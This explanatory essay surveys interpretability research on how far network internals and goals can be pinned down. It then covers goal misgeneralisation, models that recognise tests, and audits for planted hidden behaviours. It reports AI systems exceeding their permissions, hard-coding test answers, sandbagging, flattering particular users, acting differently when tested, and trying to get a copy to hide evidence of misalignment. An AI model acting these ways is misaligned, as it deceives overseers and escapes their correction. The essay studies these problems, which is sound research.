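Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the internals of two-layer linear networks can vary. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to produce hidden activations, and the second multiplies those by W₂ to produce the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ recodes the hidden activations without changing the output for any input.

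Suppose a network receives an object's colour A (1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape B (1 for round, −1 for square), and should output A. Network 1 copies both inputs into its hidden units and outputs the first unit. Network 2 multiplies the inputs by a matrix Q with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so its hidden units are A + B and B, and it outputs the first minus the second. Network 3 stores only the colour.

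| Object | Hidden units, network 1 | Hidden units, network 2 | Hidden units, network 3 | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red round | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Red square | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Blue round | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| Blue square | −1, −1 | −2, −1 | −1, 0 | −1 |

A common way to study a network is to fit a linear decoder, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts some property of the input. A decoder that reads only the first unit gives the colour in network 1, but in network 2 it gives 0 for both red squares and blue round objects. A new decoder fitted to network 2 recovers the colour by subtracting the second unit from the first. But a new decoder can also recover the shape from either network, although shape affects neither network's output. Successful decoding therefore shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses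 it.

Another common method is to check which inputs produce similar activations. One measure of similarity multiplies the activations for two objects unit by unit and adds the results. In network 2, a red round object scores −1 with a red square and 1 with a blue round object, so an observer might conclude that the network sorts by shape. Network 3 gives 1 and −1 for the same pairs, and network 1 gives 0 for both. Braun and colleagues showed how much hidden activations can vary without changing the output by choosing weights for which a plot of the activations formed the shape of an elephant. In a non-linear network that classifies handwritten digits, they made the activations for 1,024 images together form a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label for any training image.

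The three networks also differ in how much noise in their weights affects their output. Noise in the input affects them all equally, because they compute the same function. But if every weight in both layers has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean squared error of the output is about 0.03 for network 3, 0.04 for network 1 and 0.07 for network 2. Braun and colleagues proved that, with the noise scaled to suit each layer, the most robust linear networks are those that minimise the combined size of their hidden activations and output weights. These most robust networks all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and the training data determine that pattern.

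Comparing similarities can be informative if there is reason to think that training favoured compact solutions. Good performance on new data isn't such a reason, since networks with very different activations can perform equally well. Compactness also doesn't guarantee that a network uses the intended concept. If the training data contained only objects that were red and round or blue and square, the network with the smallest weights would rely equally on colour and shape.

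### What counts as the same representation

Researchers call two networks functionally similar if their outputs are alike, and representationally similar if their internal activations are. Outputs are easy to compare because each one has a fixed meaning. To compare activations, a researcher first has to decide which differences to ignore, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023). Most measures ignore the order of the units. Some also ignore rotations, and others ignore every invertible linear change, on the grounds that the next layer could undo it. Networks 1 and 2 count as identical if all invertible linear changes are ignored, but not if only rotations are. Critics of ignoring all these changes object that training is sensitive to them, and that measures that ignore them treat nearly all representations as equal when there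 are more units than inputs to compare.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines both kinds of similarity in terms of information. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information relevant to that task. They are representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. Representational similarity therefore guarantees functional similarity for any task that the input determines, but the reverse isn't true. For example, networks 1 and 3 are functionally similar for colour, but retraining only their output layers to report shape would succeed with network 1 and fail with network 3.

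In practice, the answer also depends on how flexible a translation the observer allows between the two representations. Almudévar and Ortega point out that representations that look different to an observer with simple tools can look identical to one with more expressive tools. This flexibility matters a great deal when researchers try to identify which algorithm a network implements.

### Many explanations of one small network

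Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the algorithm inside a trained network and identify which parts carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations.

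They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still answer correctly when the rest is removed. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit so that the gates fitted the activations. On average, about 536 sets of assignments fitted each circuit. Part of this ambiguity comes from choosing which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold for "on" is 0.5, but an AND gate if it is 1.5.

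Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". An interchange intervention tests whether some neurons carry out a step of an algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input, replace those neurons' activations with the ones from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 ways of locating them that passed every such test, with at least one for each algorithm.

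As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once, at least up to four, reduced the number of interpretations, much as adding a second rule reduced the number of reasoning shortcuts.

Some of these explanations are compatible. If a network has two colour detectors and either one is enough, each belongs to a working circuit, and the network contains both. Testing a part with the rest of the network removed also shows only what it can do alone, which may differ from what it does in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states and give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit still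 left more than one explanation, and they didn't show that the stricter criteria would leave only one.

The networks studied are tiny, and language models may behave differently. The one larger network, which told handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. An engineer who only wants to predict or control the output might accept any of them.

### When every algorithm fits

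A network may spread one concept over many neurons, so researchers often transform a layer's activations with an invertible map before swapping anything. They usually choose a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be anything at all, the test becomes empty. Any network then counts as implementing any algorithm, under five assumptions:

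1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
2. Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same answers.

Roughly, the second assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can work out the input from them and calculate any variable in the algorithm. The third assumption means that, after a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The test therefore counts a calculation done by the map as if the network had done it.

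An agent with a colour detector and a shape detector would then be classified as one that compares mismatch with shape, and an agent with a mismatch detector would be classified as one that looks at colour. Network 3 partly avoids this problem because it breaks the second assumption. Its hidden units have the same activations for red round and red square objects, so no map can recover shape from them. Anderson's proof about mental imagery had the same limit, because a rival theory had to preserve every distinction the original made.

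Sutter and colleagues found that such maps are also easy to learn. They used language models from the Pythia family and a sentence-completion task. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should complete the sentence with "Juana". Non-linear maps perfectly aligned an algorithm for this task with models whose weights were still random. The maps also worked on small trained models that never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover those models because they don't satisfy its fifth assumption.

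The proof no longer works if only linear maps are allowed. In the experiments, the scores of linear maps also roughly tracked the model's own ability, but they sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself. The restriction also needs a justification, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. The non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the data used to fit them.

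With the linear restriction, a network's internals can distinguish between algorithms that produce the same answers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without trying to identify it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If the networks share an algorithm, linear maps should relate their activations to each other about as well as they relate each network's activations to those of its variants.

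One test of the method compared six hand-built algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting ones. This is encouraging, but the method still requires knowing which parts of a network can be altered without changing its algorithm.

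### When equal outputs determine the representation

Why should a linear map relate two networks at all? For the last layer of a language model, there is a theorem. Such a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), which is a much richer record than a single choice. In the usual design, the probability of token y after text x is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

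where f(x) is the model's final internal description of the text, a list of M numbers, g(y) is a list of M numbers for the token, and the sum is over all tokens y′. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* is the title of the 2020 paper on which later versions of the theorem build. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′ also of length M, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text:

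1. Choose a reference token y₀. The logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y₀|x) is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), because the sums cancel.
2. The two models therefore agree on this quantity for every text and every token.
3. Pick M other tokens, and let the columns of a matrix L be the differences g(y) − g(y₀). Let L′ be the same matrix for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L is invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

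The diversity condition makes this possible. It requires the differences between tokens to span all M directions, so that L can be invertible. The descriptions of texts must also span all M directions, which makes A invertible. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer components in its descriptions, so it should meet the condition easily.

*All or None* (2024) gives an example where the condition fails. Descriptions have two components, and the three tokens have the lists (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first component of f(x) adds the same amount to every token's score, so another model could distort that component in any non-linear way without changing the probabilities. The three networks that output colour also fail the condition, because one output cannot cover two directions and leaves shape unconstrained.

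When the theorem applies, any concept that is a weighted sum of one model's components is also a weighted sum of the other's, so an observer who finds colour in one model this way can expect to find it in the other. But the matrix A may mix the components, so the observer can't tell from the probabilities whether a model has separate components for redness and roundness or the rotated pair P and Q. The theorem also covers only the last layer, so two models that satisfy it could compute the same final description differently in earlier layers.

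### When outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that this divergence can be as small as we like while the models' representations remain far from any linear relation.

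The proof represents the tokens' lists as arrows pointing in different directions, with each text's description closest to the arrow of its most probable token. A second model has the same arrows but assigns them to different tokens, and each text's description moves with its token. Each text has the same most probable token in both models, but the runners-up differ because the neighbouring arrows now belong to different tokens. Lengthening the arrows makes both models more certain, so the runners-up hardly affect the KL divergence. In a simulation, lengthening them from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average linear correlation between the two representations never rose above 0.001.

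Suppose one model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.005, although they disagree by a factor of 19 about each unlikely token. That disagreement is large in the logarithms of the probabilities, which the theorem uses.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with nearly equal test losses. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. These two classifiers illustrate how models with similar performance can have different representations. They don't show what happens when the probabilities nearly match, because the KL divergence between them was above 1.

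A different measure does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, which are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. If the average squared difference in logits is small enough, the representations are close to being linearly related. A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if no probability falls below some floor τ, and even then

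(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 to keep the squared logit distance under 1.

The researchers also showed the practical effect by training "teacher" networks to recognise 33 kinds of bird and attributes such as crest colour, then training "students" to imitate the teachers' outputs for the kind of bird. Students that minimised the KL divergence classified the birds better than their teachers, but linear decoders trying to recover the attributes from these students' activations scored only slightly above the 3 percent expected by chance. In one version of the students trained to match the logits, decoding accuracy came within 17 percentage points of that in the teachers. The KL students may still have encoded the attributes non-linearly,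 but an observer would have no reason to expect a decoder's directions from the teacher to work in them.

### Changing a feature instead of reading it

Changing a network's activations can reveal things that recording them can't. In network 1, a decoder can read shape from the second unit, but setting that unit to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so the network doesn't use the unit. Swapping activations can also show that a unit has the wrong label. If a unit stands for colour, giving it the value from another red object should change nothing. We can test this by giving the first unit its value for a red round object while the network processes a red square. The output stays at 1 in network 1 but becomes 2 − (−1) = 3 in network 2, which no real object produces.

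A less careful intervention, such as raising the first unit of network 2 by 1, would have missed this. It raises the output by 1, as extra redness would, even though the unit stores redness plus roundness. The same risk applies to steering, in which researchers add a fixed direction to a language model's activations to make it, say, more polite. If this works, they can control politeness, but the direction may also represent other concepts or push the model into states it would never reach by itself.

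Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a claim about a network's internals generalises only as far as the evidence and interventions that support it. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question and illustrate them with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Question | What a positive answer leaves open |
|---|---|
| Do some activations predict refusal? | Whether the model uses them to refuse |
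| Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Whether other parts could do the same, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of prompt |
| Would changing them have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Answering the last question also requires a model of what would have stayed the same, which researchers rarely have. In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest a higher level than the evidence supported. They judged the wording by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the audit does not measure how many claims are false.

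The variety of the data matters as well as the method. One technique that Joshi and colleagues discuss provably recovers whatever concepts vary between paired examples. If sentiment and topic always change together in those examples, it recovers only their combination. Similarly, if we record a network's activations only for red round and blue square objects, we can't separate colour from shape.

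Neel Nanda and colleagues take the more practical view that interpretability methods should be judged by whether they succeed at well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on that task and fail elsewhere. They point to probes that worked on the data used to build them but failed when the data changed. Both sides could accept a method that works for a narrow purpose, so the disagreement matters most when the purpose is to predict what a network will do in untested situations.

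Suppose an observer takes the agent that may switch rules on Friday and sets its suspected date component to Saturday, and the agent starts picking blue round objects. This shows that the component can cause the switch. To predict that the agent will switch when Saturday comes, the observer must also show that the real date will change the component in the same way. If setting the component to Saturday has no effect, the agent may have no rule that depends on the date, or it may store the date somewhere else.

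## What behaviour can show about an AI system's goals

To look for a part of the agent that tracks the date, an observer must already suspect a rule that changes on Friday. Developers of an AI system often have no particular wrong goal in mind, and most of their evidence is what the system does in training and in tests. A sceptical argument holds that this evidence can't settle what the system's goal is:

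1. Two goals recommend the same actions in every situation in which developers have trained or tested the system.
2. The two goals recommend different actions in some other situation.
3. Training and testing respond only to the system's actions.
4. So neither training nor testing can guarantee which of the two goals the system has.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but people disagree about how often real systems meet them and how much a developer loses without a guarantee.

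### The button and the lamp

The argument goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which discusses learned systems that choose actions by searching for ones that serve some objective. In its example, a system earns a reward when a lamp is on, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which lights it ten seconds later. A system whose objective is to have the lamp on and a system whose objective is to press the button will both press it as often as they can.

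The training records show which goal the developers intended, because the reward arrives when the lamp comes on, ten seconds after each press. But training only strengthens behaviour that earned reward, and a system whose goal is to light the lamp behaves the same as one whose goal is to press. So training may produce a system with a different goal, even when the records make the intended one clear.

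Hubinger and colleagues also concluded that most systems that do well in an ambiguous training environment will have the wrong objective, because many wrong objectives fit the environment and only one right one does. Counting objectives this way gives a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of them. The same paper gives several reasons to think some are more likely than others, including a bias towards simple solutions.

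### Goals that training cannot separate

Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. Let S be the set of conditions under which developers can train a system, U the objective they train it on, and Ũ a rival objective. The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition in S. The rival *diverges substantially* from U if, under some condition outside S, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U.

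Suppose that training may produce any agent that acts optimally by U throughout S. If S is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent rival, then training may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralises. The proof is short:

1. Imagine an agent that acts optimally for Ũ under all conditions, inside and outside S.
2. Inside S, any policy that is optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U, so this agent acts optimally by U.
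3. Training may therefore produce it.
4. Under the condition where the objectives diverge, the agent still pursues Ũ competently, and does very badly by U.

The proof uses only half of the definition of ambiguity, namely that every policy optimal for the rival objective is also optimal for the developers' objective. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for arriving by noon, and the rival objective is to arrive as early as possible. Many policies are optimal for the developers' objective but not for the rival, so the environment isn't ambiguous by the definition. But every policy that is optimal for the rival also gets the robot there by noon whenever that is possible, so a robot that always hurries would pass its training.

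### The code checker

Friedl and colleagues apply this result to systems that answer questions. They call a system honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer its evaluator would consider most probable. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a system earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label. The system can also find faults the engineer would miss.

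| Code | Engineer's label | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (in training) | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious fault (in training) | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Subtle fault (new) | correct | faulty | correct |

The engineer labels all the training code correctly, but the two systems can't be told apart from those labels. By the theorem, training may produce the evaluation simulator if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and if training does not favour one equally capable agent over another.

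Mistakes in the labels can make this worse. Suppose 1 percent of the training code has subtle faults that the engineer labels as correct. The honest system loses the reward on that 1 percent while the simulator still earns it, so training now favours the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the evaluator's mistakes are predictable in this way, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm because neither system can predict them. Developers could avoid the predictable mistakes by training only on code that the engineer can judge reliably, but that would bring back the ambiguous case in the table.

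Both theorems assume that the system and the people questioning it describe the world with the same variables, so that "is this code correct?" means the same thing to each. A real system might sort code by some property that has no human name, as P and Q mixed redness with roundness. Without the assumption, training may still produce the evaluation simulator, so the developers are no better off. Honesty also becomes harder to define, because a system with no variable for correctness has no belief about correctness to report.

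Even if real systems lack the concepts that a rival goal needs, they could still give the same answers as a system with that goal. A system that knows nothing about engineers can't deliberately predict what an engineer would say, but it would give the same answers as the simulator if it reported whether code has an obvious fault.

### Training has preferences

Training tends to produce networks that follow simple rules, as Mingard's experiments showed, so some of the goals that fit the data are much more likely to be learned than others. Ambiguous data would do little harm if the most likely goal were reliably the intended one.

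The theorem's definition of indifference already allows for preferences of this kind. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. For the theorem not to apply, developers would need to know that their training method avoids the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues state the result more strongly in the abstract than in the theorem. There they leave out the condition about indifference and say that no training based on feedback about behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty.

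It is also unclear which goal training is more likely to produce. An evaluation simulator may have to work out both what the code does and what an engineer would notice, which seems more complicated than honesty. But looking for faults only as hard as an engineer does is less work than finding them all. Hubinger and colleagues give a general reason why substitute goals can be easier to pursue. People care directly about food and avoiding pain, although evolution selected them for spreading their genes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

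The theorems also show only that training *may* produce the wrong goal, and a developer could reasonably accept a small enough chance of that. Tests help to estimate this chance, but only partly. Suppose a developer initially assigns a 60 percent probability to a code checker being honest, 10 percent to it being the evaluation simulator, and 30 percent to it having a goal that would fail some test. If the system passes every test, the developer should raise the probability of honesty to 86 percent and that of the simulator to 14 percent. Honesty is still six times as probable as the simulator, as it was before the tests, so that ratio has to come from knowledge about training. Experiments such as the one with the coin provide only a little of that knowledge.

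Companies already make judgements of this kind. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Which differences matter

Many differences between goals will never affect anyone, and ambiguity about a reward is harmless if it doesn't change the answer to the question being asked. The simulator is as useful as an honest system if the code checker only ever sees code that the engineer could have judged, but people want a code checker mainly for code that the engineer can't judge.

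Developers also have to foresee what the system will be able to do. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors. It keeps the house clean until it gets a chance to scatter the dust again, then scatters it to have more to sweep.

Two goals that lead to the same behaviour can start to lead to different behaviour just because the system learns something new. In another of their examples, a robot's goal is for as little stuff as possible to exist, and it wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns where the dirt goes. The house can stay the same, so a developer who compared the house in testing with the house in use would find no warning.

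### Tests for a particular rival

Developers who can name a rival goal can often build a situation in which it would lead to different behaviour from the intended goal. For the code checker, they could write a correct program, add a subtle fault, and ask the system whether the program is correct. The developers would know about the fault, but an engineer who saw only the finished program would not. An honest system would answer "faulty", while a system that simulates the engineer would answer "correct".

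A system that says what the people who added the fault believe could also pass this test. To distinguish it from an honest system, the developers would need a fault that nobody knows about, but then nobody could check the answer until someone found the fault another way.

Tests for a particular failure can still be very informative. OpenAI built one only after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompted it. The test measured whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's score could mean that it respects its limits, or that it does so only when it recognises a test.

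### When a system can recognise a test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds the premise that a system's actions may depend on a signal that it is being tested. The signal can be anything the system perceives more often in tests than in use, such as a formatting style. Two hypotheses about a system's alignment are *normatively indistinguishable* under a set of tests if they give the same probability to every record the tests could produce.

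The theorem applies when the tests cover a finite set of interactions, the system's policy may depend on the signal, and two hypotheses agree on all the tested interactions but differ on others. Under these conditions, no result from those tests can show which hypothesis is true.

The third condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the proof would also hold for systems that couldn't recognise tests. Developers can normally find out how a system will respond to a request by making the request. Recognition matters because a system that recognises tests may respond one way when developers try the request and another way in use.

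Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. One always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky short cut. Every test layout had guardrails, and over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In use, where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48 percent. A single test layout without guardrails would very probably have exposed the second agent, so the example mainly supports varying the tests.

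In a second experiment, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one label when its instructions indicated an evaluation and another when they indicated deployment. The model labelled every new request correctly when the instructions kept their original wording, but only 459 of 2,880 cases correctly when the instructions were reworded. This shows that a language model can learn to change its behaviour in response to a cue, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces this behaviour.

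A system can behave differently in tests and real use only to the extent that it can tell them apart. Suppose the two are equally common, and the system's observations carry I nats (natural units of information) about which one it is in. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can then differ between them by at most √(2I). A signal that identifies the setting correctly 55 percent of the time carries about 0.005 nats, which limits the difference to 10 percentage points. For a signal that is right 90 percent of the time, the formula gives a limit of 86 points, slightly above the true maximum of 80.

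### How far current models recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which made testing before release less reliable. Anthropic had already withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit crimes such as blackmail, according to the model's system card (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour in them to be representative.

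Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has measured how often OpenAI's models mention that they may be in a test. According to the news site Forkast, an early version of GPT-5.5 did so in 43 percent of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 percent, and GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort in 41.1 percent.

These figures are hard to interpret. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the fall to 16 percent could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned fewer of them. The figures also come only from tests, so they don't measure how well a model can tell tests from real conversations. A model that suspected a test in 41 percent of both could not tell them apart.

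Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The model could therefore behave differently in tests, but Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

A model that recognises a test can score better or worse as a result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such recognition has already influenced alignment tests. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction. The model would then comply with a dangerous request and fail, and its score would make it look worse than it behaves in use.

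Developers can partly avoid the problem by monitoring real use. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits its alignment tests, and it monitors all external use of the model that involves tools. This provides evidence from the situations that matter, but only once the model is already acting in them. OpenAI also says in the card that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, this applies to monitoring the model's reasoning, while monitors given only its actions perform better than before.

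A model that also learned to evade the monitors would leave a clean record everywhere. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, wrote in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies. In some incidents OpenAI had reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks outsiders could check for learned evasion only with deep access to a company's internal systems, which testing before release doesn't normally provide.

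### Audits for planted goals

Developers can examine a system's internals as well as its actions. To test how much this helps, researchers plant a known behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor can find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify the hidden behaviours of 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

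The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58 percent with the best tool, which did not use the audited model's internals. With this tool, another AI model wrote many openings of plain text, and the audited model continued them.

Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. They worked best on the group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, where they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. When the training against confession also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time on the hardest models, which had received this stricter training and had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

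Some tools failed even though they pointed to the right subject. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A tool found internal features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent using it asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

The most useful tools gave the investigating agent ideas about what to test. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent discover this. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

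A more capable auditor might use the tools in *AuditBench* better, so its results don't show that internals are generally less useful than behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which human auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to behaviour alone was not enough to identify these models. Several methods that use internals showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming. The game included only ten models and one team of auditors, so it gives no reliable detection rate.

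How researchers train a behaviour into a model also affects whether auditors find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked, which made them harder to audit. Across a different set of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words revealed more about the hidden behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). An auditor can therefore fail because training damaged the model, even if the model concealed nothing.

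*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find because narrow training changes only a small part of a model's representations. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the damage from such training can also make planted behaviours harder to find.

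An auditor of a real system also doesn't know whether it has a hidden goal. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it does, and that the auditor can check every guess, so there are no false alarms. If the audit finds a hidden goal 58 percent of the time when there is one, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent. At the 22 percent success rate for the hardest models, finding nothing lowers it only to about 8 percent.
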